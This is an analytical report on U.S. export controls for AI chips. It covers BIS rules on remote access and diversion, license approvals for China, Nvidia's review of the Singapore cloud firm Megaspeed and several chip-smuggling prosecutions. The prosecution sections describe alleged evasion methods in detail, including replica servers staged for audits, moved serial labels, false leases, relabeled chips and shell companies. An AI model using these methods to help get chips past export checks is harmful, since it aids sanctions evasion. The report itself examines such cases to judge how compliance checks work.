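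If the carmakers cancel in June and the data center then rents 1,000 of the chips to the company in Hangzhou, the data center's owner or operator needs a license. Nothing crosses a border, but the rule also covers later changes in use. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies whether or not the person holding the chips took part in the original sale. BIS has therefore given much of the responsibility to the operator, which at least has a list of its customers.

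That list may not be enough, because a broker in Singapore could rent the 1,000 chips and sublet them to the company in Hangzhou. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so it would apply to this arrangement, but the operator might see only the broker's name and payments. The operator would then need the same kinds of evidence that a server maker needs, such as the broker's ownership records, website and source of money.

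BIS also limited a common exemption. Under the *de minimis* provisions, a foreign-made product is normally exempt from the EAR if controlled U.S. parts make up only a small share of its value. According to Morrison Foerster, companies cannot use those provisions when there is knowledge of a prohibited use under § 744.24. A company that builds U.S. chips into a larger foreign system therefore still has to ask who will use it.

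Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case. Applying by the deadline is not enough, so whether an operator meets it depends partly on how fast BIS works.

The rule does not treat logging in to a server as an export in itself. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. BIS controls the shipment or transfer of the chips and asks what they will be used for. These controls apply differently to a Chinese company that rents servers in Virginia, because those servers have never left the United States. The Institute for Security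 and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers and reports that Congress has been considering a bill to bring some foreign access to U.S. data centers under export controls.

### Licenses for five more countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license for advanced chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil regardless of what the seller knows, because of "an unacceptable risk of diversion." The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser's office. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter license requirements and other measures, which gives their governments a reason to look for smugglers.

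A license requirement based on the country is the simplest of these rules to apply, because the seller needs only a delivery address to know that it must apply to BIS. Even if a Malaysian-owned buyer seems honest, or its red flags have good explanations, the seller can no longer ship without asking BIS. The rule is less effective against a smuggler who gives a false destination. A buyer in the Philippines, for example, would still fall under the older tests, and smugglers can move their front companies there.

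Under the exception for companies with a U.S. headquarters or parent, the exporter must report its sales but needs no license. A U.S. cloud company can keep supplying its own data center in Johor without waiting for a license, while a nearby Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. BIS presumably trusts U.S. companies more because it can investigate and punish them more easily.

Until November, a seller in Malaysia mainly had to make sure that the buyer did not have a Chinese parent. Under the exception, the seller can now avoid the license by showing that the buyer has an American parent, which gives smugglers a new reason to invent one. Anyone can register a company in Delaware in a day or two, so registration doesn't prove that the parent is headquartered in the United States. Before relying on the exception, a seller should check that the parent has directors, staff and a working office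 there, and then find out who owns it.

BIS makes the final decision for all other buyers in the five countries. It can use intelligence reports and other companies' license applications, which no exporter can search. But it depends on the applicant for much of the information about the sale, and it must process many more applications. Its decisions about China itself are the best evidence of how it uses this power.

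### What BIS approved for China

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. Such applications were previously very likely to fail. The H200 has about the same computing power as the H100 but more memory. Sales are capped by volume, and the exporter must show that they will not take factory capacity away from chips for U.S. customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export.

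The law firm Pillsbury explains that no company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau may control the laboratory, which can test a sample it chooses from each batch. Such a test could reveal that someone has put more powerful chips in the shipment, but not who will use the chips in China.

The license takes the decision away from the exporter, but BIS relies on the Chinese buyer to do much of the checking once the chips arrive. According to the Federal Register text, the ultimate consignee must use "rigorous" procedures to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. A Chinese cloud provider that wanted to serve a military university would therefore be responsible for keeping that university out.

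License decisions are normally confidential. On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of them. The committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact total of 879,868, about 26 percent of the number requested.

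The approvals date from December 2025 through May 2026, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest known recipients:

| Chinese group | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
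| BYD | 4,000 | – |

These add up to 572,000 chips, which leaves about 308,000 for other buyers. If Tencent received 75,000 H200s, it would have almost 100 times the computing power that it and other Chinese companies could rent from a foreign data center before § 744.24 applied. The two policies are formally compatible, since both leave the decision to BIS, but together they make it harder to argue that it is dangerous for a company to use 760 chips in Malaysia when BIS has allowed it to buy 75,000 in China.

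Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. This list is separate from the Entity List and does not by itself forbid exports. According to Inquisitr, some of the buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licenses. BIS therefore did not overlook an existing entry in those cases, though it could still have known why the Pentagon was about to add them.

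For due diligence, the committee's most serious allegation is that Nvidia had asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales to Chinese companies. The committee's announcement does not name these firms or say whether BIS approved their involvement. If BIS did approve them, it failed to recognize suspicious intermediaries, a task the November rule now gives it for five more countries. When BIS approved sales to Tencent and Alibaba, however, it knew who the buyers were and decided to let them have the chips, so critics of those approvals are objecting to the policy rather than to how BIS vetted the buyers.

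The records also don't show that the chips arrived, since the tables, dated May 11, 2026, list the sales as "Approved, not shipped". EconoTimes also reports that Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licenses. This makes it somewhat less likely that the H200s Chinese universities reported buying later in the year were imported under a license. It doesn't rule this out, because the tables end in May and Nvidia may have delivered some chips before it stopped shipping.

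Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the new policy in January by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security". AP's *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026) reported on December 2 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was to face questions in the Senate about the sales. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that allowing H200 sales makes enforcement harder and gives China high-end chips that it could not otherwise get. An investigator who finds an H200 in Shenzhen now has to check whether BIS approved the company that has it.

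## What did Nvidia's review of Megaspeed find, and what did trade records show?

Until November 2026, Nvidia and its partners could ship advanced chips to a cloud company in Singapore without asking BIS, as long as the company had no parent in China and no other restriction applied. They had to judge for themselves whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider, met those conditions. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, for between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion. U.S. prosecutors allege that three men diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed says it follows the law, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

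### The review in 2023

Megaspeed sought to become an Nvidia customer in 2023. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions under oath about Nvidia's review of Megaspeed before two House committees on December 2, 2026, and the committees released the transcript five days later. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026), a committee aide told Teter that Megaspeed had no reported revenue when it sought to become a customer, and that its ownership had passed to an apparent shell company only days earlier. When the aide asked whether the review had found any significant issues, Teter replied that the process "did not find any red flags".

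It is unclear whether Nvidia's reviewers knew about the revenue and the new owner and decided that neither mattered, or never looked. The difference could be legally important, because BIS can treat disregard of a known fact as knowledge but probably can't treat a simple failure to look the same way.

A reviewer could have found the change of owner cheaply, since Singapore's company registry sells extracts that name a company's shareholders. Both facts could have innocent explanations. A new cloud provider earns nothing until it has chips to rent out, and investors often set up a holding company to own a new business. But a company without revenue cannot pay for billions of dollars of chips by itself, so someone else had to be paying. A reviewer who asked who that was would also have had to ask who was behind the shell company.

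Senator Tom Cotton raised other warning signs in a letter to the Commerce Secretary dated October 14, 2025, which SWARK Today (2025) published. Citing a recent investigative report, Cotton called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, which he described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. He also mentioned near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and purchases through a subsidiary of Inspur, a sanctioned Chinese company. This evidence is secondhand, and an office that was nearly empty in 2025 may have looked different in 2023. The connection to 7Road would have mattered most to a reviewer. A spin-off can be fully independent of its former parent, but the seller would need to confirm that it was.

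### The 2023 facts and BIS's red flags

In 2023, BIS's list of red flags in Supplement No. 3 to part 732 already included a customer with "little or no business background." BIS had also published advice on public information and market data in October 2022, but it did not publish its list for chip sellers until May 2025.

| What the aide or Cotton described | Under the rules and guidance of 2023 | Under the May 2025 list |
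|---|---|---|
| No reported revenue | Probably a red flag, as a sign of little business background | Not a red flag by itself, but BIS advises checking whether the customer's business fits the order |
| An apparent shell company as the new owner | From November 17, 2023, a sale needed a license if the ultimate parent had its headquarters in China | A red flag if the seller cannot determine where the ultimate parent has its headquarters |
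| A new customer after October 2022 | Not suspicious by itself | A red flag, unless it had received such chips from someone else before then |
| Origins in a Chinese company | A reason to ask about the parent | A reason to trace the ownership |

If the aide described Megaspeed correctly, Nvidia had at least one red flag under the older guidance and would probably have had two under the newer list. It would be unfair to fault the 2023 review for omitting questions that BIS had not yet published. But by its own account, Nvidia was still selling to Megaspeed when the new list appeared, and it could have checked the company again.

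If Nvidia had found a red flag, it could still have sold to Megaspeed after asking who owned the shell company and who was financing the purchases, as long as the answers made sense. The weakness in Teter's account is that Nvidia's review found no red flags, so the company had no reason to ask.

### Warnings from two governments

The U.S. government became suspicious within about a year. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for diverted chips found suspicious activity, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Nvidia knew by late 2024 that Commerce was checking Megaspeed's shipments after delivery, according to the page index in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter,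 Nvidia's counsel, also testified that U.S. authorities asked for records related to Megaspeed around then, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports.

In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies over suspected false declarations in server purchases. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether anyone had sent them on from there. In May, BIS asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive.

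Teter told the committees that no one had raised a concern about diversion. That may be literally true, since officials can ask for records without telling a supplier what they suspect. But two requests for records and a series of government checks are a better reason to reexamine a customer than most of BIS's red flags. An honest customer might match several red flags by accident, but it would rarely attract this much attention from investigators.

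That summer, Nvidia also asked the government about the investigation. Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, after Singapore's police had questioned Megaspeed's chief executive. He later told Megaspeed's lawyer about his conversations with BIS, even though Nvidia was supposed to be checking Megaspeed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) quotes Teter as saying that one "must consider the possibility" that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was in a relationship with Megaspeed's chief executive, wanted this contact as a favor to her.

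Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report about these contacts. The headline gives the order of events but does not establish that one caused the other. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), the newspaper's unnamed sources gave a less suspicious explanation, that Commerce paused its work because the Justice Department asked it to. An unnamed Commerce official said that the investigators refused to meet Teter and that Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book".

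### The crates in Malaysia

Nvidia eventually sent its own staff to check Megaspeed's hardware. At a site in Malaysia, someone told them they could not open the crates. Teter then had Megaspeed added to Nvidia's internal "no-sell" list. "I was the person who said let's block them," he testified, according to the transcript quoted in Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026).

This is the clearest case of a check working as BIS intended. Nvidia could not tell whether the crates held servers, packing material or nothing, but it did not need to know, because a seller should stop shipping to a customer that refuses an inspection until it gets an answer.

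Accounts differ on when Nvidia blocked Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice departments and an Nvidia spokesman say it was in June 2025. Teter was "certain" that it happened in October and unsure about anything earlier. Nvidia may have restricted sales in June and made the block formal in October, but this is a guess.

If Nvidia stopped doing business with Megaspeed in June, it did so within weeks of BIS's request for records, and a refusal in October cannot have been the reason. If it stopped in October, it waited about five months after that request, until its own staff ran into trouble. Teter gave another reason on a call with a White House official in about August 2026, according to a person familiar with the call. He said Nvidia had stopped because of bad publicity around Megaspeed's former chief executive.

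Nvidia did not tell the U.S. government about the block, according to Teter. Dropping the customer was enough under BIS's guidance. But BIS was investigating Megaspeed at the time and would presumably have wanted to know that there were crates nobody was allowed to open.

Nvidia also does not automatically tell server makers when it adds a company to the list, so a server maker that already has the chips can keep filling the blocked company's orders. Teter confirmed that Nvidia can see who its server makers' customers are, which gives it the information to enforce a block further down the supply chain. He also agreed that Nvidia should not supply a server maker if it knows the servers are going to a cloud company that diverts chips.

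The trade compliance team reported to Teter, but he described export compliance as "a team and companywide effort" and agreed with a congressman that no single person had been responsible for such decisions. The news about the crates reached the general counsel, so this was not a plain case of the self-blinding that BIS warns about. It is less clear whether anyone compared the 2023 review with the requests the government made a year later.

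### What the Malaysian records show

In November 2026, Mackenzie Hawkins of Bloomberg reported outside evidence about Megaspeed, and *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes it. According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. That was five months after the earlier date for the block and at most about two months after the later one.

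The price is a rough test of whether the records describe the goods correctly:

$787 million ÷ 17,544 ≈ $44,900 per chip

That price is plausible for one of Nvidia's best chips and far too high for ordinary computer parts. An importer could still have declared the wrong goods, but it would have had little reason to invent an expensive shipment of the chips that investigators were looking for.

The records are therefore good evidence that someone imported a large number of these chips into Malaysia in Megaspeed's name. They also show that the block, whenever it began, did not stop new Nvidia hardware from reaching the company.

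The trade records do not show that anyone broke the law. Malaysia was not yet on the list of destinations that need a license, so the shipment was legal unless Megaspeed had a parent in China or another restriction applied. The records also don't show whether Nvidia knew about the shipment. A server maker may have bought the chips months earlier and delivered them to fill an old order. This is more plausible if Nvidia imposed the block in October, since a server maker could hardly have cancelled every order by November, than if Nvidia had banned all shipments since June.

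An import record also says nothing about what happened next. The chips could have gone into a Malaysian data center, stayed in a warehouse or left for China in the same crates. Someone would have to look for them, and this many would be hard to hide once they were running. Nvidia sells the GB300 mainly in racks of 72 chips, each of which draws roughly 130 kilowatts. If the records count individual chips, and all of them came in such racks:

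17,544 ÷ 72 ≈ 244 racks

244 × 130 kilowatts ≈ 32 megawatts

The racks would need a large data center with more than three times the 10 megawatts at which BIS recommends additional scrutiny. An investigator could ask Megaspeed to show a lease for that much capacity, then ask the landlord to confirm it. If no such lease existed, most of the racks would have to be switched off or located elsewhere.

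### The missing 50,000 chips

Nvidia had given U.S. officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. Bloomberg also found that this count was 50,000 too low. If Megaspeed bought about 136,000 chips in all, the count left out more than a third of them.

The gap of 50,000 chips could have causes other than shipment to China. Nvidia may have made its count before the November shipment arrived, but that would explain only 17,544 of the missing chips, leaving more than 32,000. Partners might have reported their sales late or recorded them under another company's name. The two counts might also use different units, since some of Nvidia's products combine several processors. But each of these explanations means that Nvidia did not know how much hardware one of its large customers had. If Nvidia starts an inventory check from the wrong total, it can find every item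 on its list and still miss thousands of chips.

This weakens Nvidia's assurance to Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December, Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it didn't say how many chips it had found. The November statement is also hard to reconcile with the crates in Malaysia, unless Megaspeed had let Nvidia's staff open them by then.

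Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators. Two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment. Megaspeed may have moved its servers after the visit, or an operator may have known them only under another tenant's name. The operators could also have been wrong or lying. A visit report with serial numbers, dates and photographs would help explain the discrepancy. Without one, there are only the conflicting statements, though the operators have less reason than Nvidia to defend the earlier checks.

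In mid-November 2025, Nvidia also said that it had asked the U.S. government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed, and had been told no. Nvidia had already cut off Megaspeed by then, whichever date for the block is correct. If Teter is right that Nvidia never mentioned the block, officials answered without knowing that Nvidia no longer trusted Megaspeed enough to sell to it.

During Teter's interview, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked whether he was surprised that the media knew more about Nvidia's customers than Nvidia did. The excerpt appears in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Bloomberg reported a year after the shipment, when the records were available and Megaspeed was already notorious. A seller that searched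 the same records in 2023 would have found little about a company that had barely started trading. By 2025, though, Nvidia could have combined import records with its own sales data and its partners' reports, giving it more information than any journalist had.

### Nvidia's defense

Nvidia describes its dealings with Megaspeed as ordinary business. Asked whether he knew of Megaspeed diverting chips to China, Teter said, "I don't think I know that even today". He pointed out that chips have no built-in tracking, and compared them to Dell laptops and to the Toyota trucks that the militant group ISIS uses.

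The comparison to Dell laptops works for a chip that has passed through several owners, but less well for Megaspeed, which Nvidia had reviewed and which was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026. Dell has no reason to know where each of its laptops is, but it would probably notice if a new company with no revenue ordered billions of dollars' worth of them.

Jensen Huang has argued that diversion is hard for Nvidia to control because it probably involves a "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). That would excuse Nvidia for not knowing who Megaspeed's customers were, but not for overlooking warning signs about Megaspeed itself.

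It is also unclear what result would have led Nvidia to suspect diversion. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's index, Teter did not know whether even fifty missing Blackwell chips would have raised concerns. At $44,900 each, fifty chips would cost more than $2 million. Some equipment always goes missing from inventories through clerical errors, so a company might reasonably tolerate a small gap, but it should set the limit before it starts counting.

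On December 6, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department had no evidence that Nvidia was violating the law and called it a "good corporate citizen", according to Compliance Week's *Blanche defends Nvidia compliance program, blames third parties for chip diversion* (2026). His statement matters because his department leads the criminal investigation and has seen evidence that Congress and journalists have not. But that investigation is still open, and a company can act lawfully and still do a poor job of checking its customers. Nvidia could also face a civil penalty without a criminal case, since civil penalties do not always require proof that a company knew of the violation.

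### Where the investigations stand

Singapore's police finished investigating Megaspeed's former chief executive in February 2026 and concluded that there was not enough evidence that she had committed an offense. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, and they warned her and barred her from returning to the country. Singapore says it asked the United States for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance". The servers had already left for Malaysia, so the police would have needed evidence from abroad to show where the servers went.

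BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, effective November 23, 2026. The listing covers everything subject to the EAR. BIS can list a company as a national security risk without proving a violation in court. The listing came about two years after BIS began investigating, so for most of that time a seller that checked Megaspeed's name against the government's lists would have found no match.

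On December 8, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment that connects Megaspeed to a smuggling case they had brought in March. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names the new defendant as Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers containing Nvidia chips for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. Shao and one of the other two defendants are fugitives, and the third is awaiting trial, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026). The indictment does not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part.

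The indictment also alleges that Shao used companies he controlled to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. If so, a server maker's records would have listed those servers under other names. A search for "Megaspeed" in Nvidia's partners' sales or in the Malaysian import records could therefore have missed them.

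## What do the smuggling prosecutions show about the checks?

If Shao hid Megaspeed's orders behind other companies, the server makers that filled them checked the wrong customers. Sellers rarely learn exactly how a customer deceived them, but prosecutors can find out by obtaining private messages, bank records and surveillance video. Court papers are therefore the most detailed evidence of how the checks fail, though they give only the government's side. The accounts below are allegations except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

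### Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer

On March 19, 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

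According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three defendants arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025. The department does not claim that all of them went to China. It says at least $510 million worth did between late April and mid-May 2025, and gives no figure for other periods. It also gives no chip count, but at $280,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, $510 million would buy roughly 1,000 to 1,800 servers, or 8,000 to 15,000 chips.

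The indictment calls the buyer "Company-1". Quartz (2026) reports that Bloomberg identified it as OBON, a Thai company that created Siam AI. Siam AI is a national cloud project and was the first company in Thailand to become an official Nvidia Cloud Partner. Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended one of its events in Bangkok in December 2024. OBON is not a defendant. If Bloomberg is right, a reviewer who checked a company registry and searched the web would have found a real business with a good reason to buy AI servers.

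Company-1 ordered the servers as if for its own use, and prosecutors say its executives and the defendants prepared false records naming it as the end user. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. An end-use statement is supposed to let a seller hold the customer to its stated use of the goods, but two of Super Micro's own managers allegedly helped fabricate this one.

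The purchase history was harder to disguise. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, reports that the buyer was Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in revenue. That fiscal year ended in June 2024, so at least $2.4 billion of the purchases came in the next 18 months:

$99.7 million ÷ 12 ≈ $8.3 million a month

$2.4 billion ÷ 18 ≈ $133 million a month

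Super Micro's compliance team noticed the sixteenfold increase in purchases, though it did not prove diversion, since honest cloud companies were also growing very fast. As the purchases grew, the team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The check had worked up to this point, but Liaw and Chang then allegedly took steps to get the holds removed.

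In early 2025, Liaw texted an executive at the buyer, "We need to speed these up before May 13!", when new export restrictions were due to start. In March the executive sent him a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. Under the EAR's definition of knowledge, messages like these are far more damaging than a missed red flag.

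Trade records would probably not have exposed the buyer. Blockport's *Three Tied to Super Micro, OBON Indicted in Nvidia Chip Case*, which is not a strong source, reports that OBON's imports of AI servers fell during a halt in October 2024 and surged in April and May 2025. The surge fits the prosecutors' account, but it also fits an honest company stocking up before a deadline. Import records could confirm that the servers had reached Thailand, which nobody disputed. Evidence of diversion would have had to come from shipments leaving Thailand, which were in unmarked boxes.

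### Two audits and a government inspection

A company that buys $2.5 billion worth of servers for its own use needs data center space to run them. Prosecutors say Chang helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough. A lease supplied by the customer is weaker evidence than confirmation from the landlord. BIS recommended a similar check in May 2025, when it told sellers to get an attestation from the data center.

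Super Micro's compliance team also sent people to inspect the customer. For an audit that began in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's own staff. This check was weak because someone with an interest in the sales could influence who did the inspection.

The second audit, in August 2025, was meant to be more rigorous. Prosecutors say that by then the real servers had gone to China and the group had filled the buyer's warehouses with non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. Sun planned for about 100 workers, with meals and a shuttle bus. According to Gerut's account of the indictment, a Super Micro compliance employee was elsewhere during the audit, "enjoying entertainment" at the buyer's expense. Sun reported that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses, which Liaw called "spectacular."

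Even if the servers were genuine, an auditor should have asked why they were still in those warehouses. If each of the 2,107 units was an eight-chip server worth $280,000, the customer had left about $590 million of equipment in storage. Running all of it would have taken more than 21 megawatts. A delayed data center could explain the storage, but an auditor could then have asked to see the building. Counting boxes could at best show that the goods had arrived. A company that had bought the servers for its own use should have been able to show some of them running.

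In December 2025 BIS sent its own officer to check the shipments. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared replicas again, this time moving serial number labels onto them, while surveillance cameras recorded the work. Sun then introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from the buyer's law firm. The labels linked the machines in the warehouse to those on the invoice, so anyone who relied on them alone could be fooled.

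The U.S. Department of Justice calls this an "attempt" to pass the inspection and does not say whether the officer believed it. BIS froze shipments to the buyer, and Quartz reports that the freeze was still in force when prosecutors filed the March indictment. But the chief executive of Supermicro (2026) wrote in a letter to stakeholders that the schemes had deceived "both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". If that is accurate, the replicas may have fooled BIS too, at least for a while.

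### How far the company was a victim

Super Micro is not a defendant, and it says the alleged conduct broke its policies. It cut ties with the three men, and its independent directors opened an investigation that also covers the trade compliance program. The indictment reflects fairly well on the compliance team, which saw the growth in orders, stopped shipments and tried twice to verify where the servers were.

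The team apparently lacked the power to make its decisions last. A hold is useful only if the executives who want the sale cannot remove it. The company also has a legal problem, because BIS can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's, as it did with Cadence, and Liaw sat on the board. Super Micro could answer that he was hiding the scheme from everyone else, although it received the revenue.

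Super Micro also had an earlier warning. In 2006 it pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. It had sold servers and parts through a distributor in Dubai between 2001 and 2003, and according to BIS, a senior sales executive knew or should have known about the embargo. The sums were tiny by comparison, and none of the founders faced charges. Still, the company had seen that a buyer in a permitted country could be buying for someone in a forbidden one, and that a sales executive could let it happen.

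Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). His plea makes the government's account considerably more credible, but it does not establish what Liaw knew. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), and the court moved his trial from November to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang is a fugitive.

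The December charges against Shao involve more than 1,000 servers, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). These may overlap with the servers in the March indictment, so adding the two figures could count some servers twice.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Prosecutors in Texas describe a smuggling scheme that did not require an insider at the seller. On December 8, 2025, they announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

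The Wire China identifies the seller as the computer maker Lenovo and puts the number of chips at about 7,000. Not all of them reached China. The $160 million covers everything Hsu agreed to buy, but *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), sworn by a BIS agent, says the Houston company purchased at least $60 million worth. The government seized more than $50 million worth of chips across the whole operation, including some from other sellers.

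Hsu's first order, worth $10.8 million, was for 60 baseboards, which are circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips. He told Lenovo's compliance team that they were for an end user in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. Lenovo later described its dealings with him as "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork. A domestic sale needs no export license, so the seller has less reason to ask where the goods will go next. BIS addressed this weakness only in May 2025, when it advised sellers to question domestic customers as well.

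The second order was more suspicious. Hsu asked for 300 baseboards with 2,400 chips, worth $55.6 million, and this time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. Lenovo could then have contacted that company directly, but it is not clear whether it did.

Lenovo could also have asked where the money was coming from. At a news conference reported by the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025), U.S. Attorney Nicholas Ganjei called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources". It had received more than $50 million from companies and individuals tied to China. In January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, sent Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. Lenovo's bank records would have shown a payment from Houston. But if Lenovo had asked for Hao Global's accounts, the company would have struggled to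 explain how it could pay for a $55.6 million order with virtually no assets.

The case also shows that a registry can miss a company's ties to other firms. Hong Kong's records list one individual as the sole owner of Fortune Global. The Wire China connected Fortune Global to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, because someone had set up Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address and one of Fortune Global's suppliers had called it a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. A diligent exporter could have found both clues, but only if it already knew that Fortune Global was involved.

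Agents later found warning signs further along the route. At warehouses near New York, workers covered Nvidia's labels with the name "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the chips as ordinary computer parts. Fox reports that online searches found no brand or company called Sandkyan. The papers named a Colorado company as the exporter, but when agents went to its address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. The firms that stored and shipped the pallets could have made either check in a few minutes, though BIS's advice mostly addresses sellers.

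Hsu's sentencing was set for February 2026. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say Gong organized the relabeling and Yuan helped the smugglers try to recover chips the government had detained.

### California, Florida and Singapore

In August 2025, prosecutors in California charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang over exports by a company called ALX Solutions. Prosecutors valued the exports at tens of millions of dollars. The company was founded in 2022, shortly after the first chip controls, which is the pattern BIS tells sellers to look for. Export records showed at least 20 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, while the payments came from Hong Kong and mainland China. A U.S. official in Singapore also visited the address of one declared customer and found no such company there. This check worked because the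 smugglers had apparently not expected a visit.

The buyer in the Florida case was even less convincing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people, including Hon Ning Ho of Tampa and Brian Curtis Raymond. The group allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a company that did no real estate business, and received about $3.9 million from China. Prosecutors say the group exported 400 A100s and tried to export ten computers with H100s and 50 separate H200s before law enforcement stepped in.

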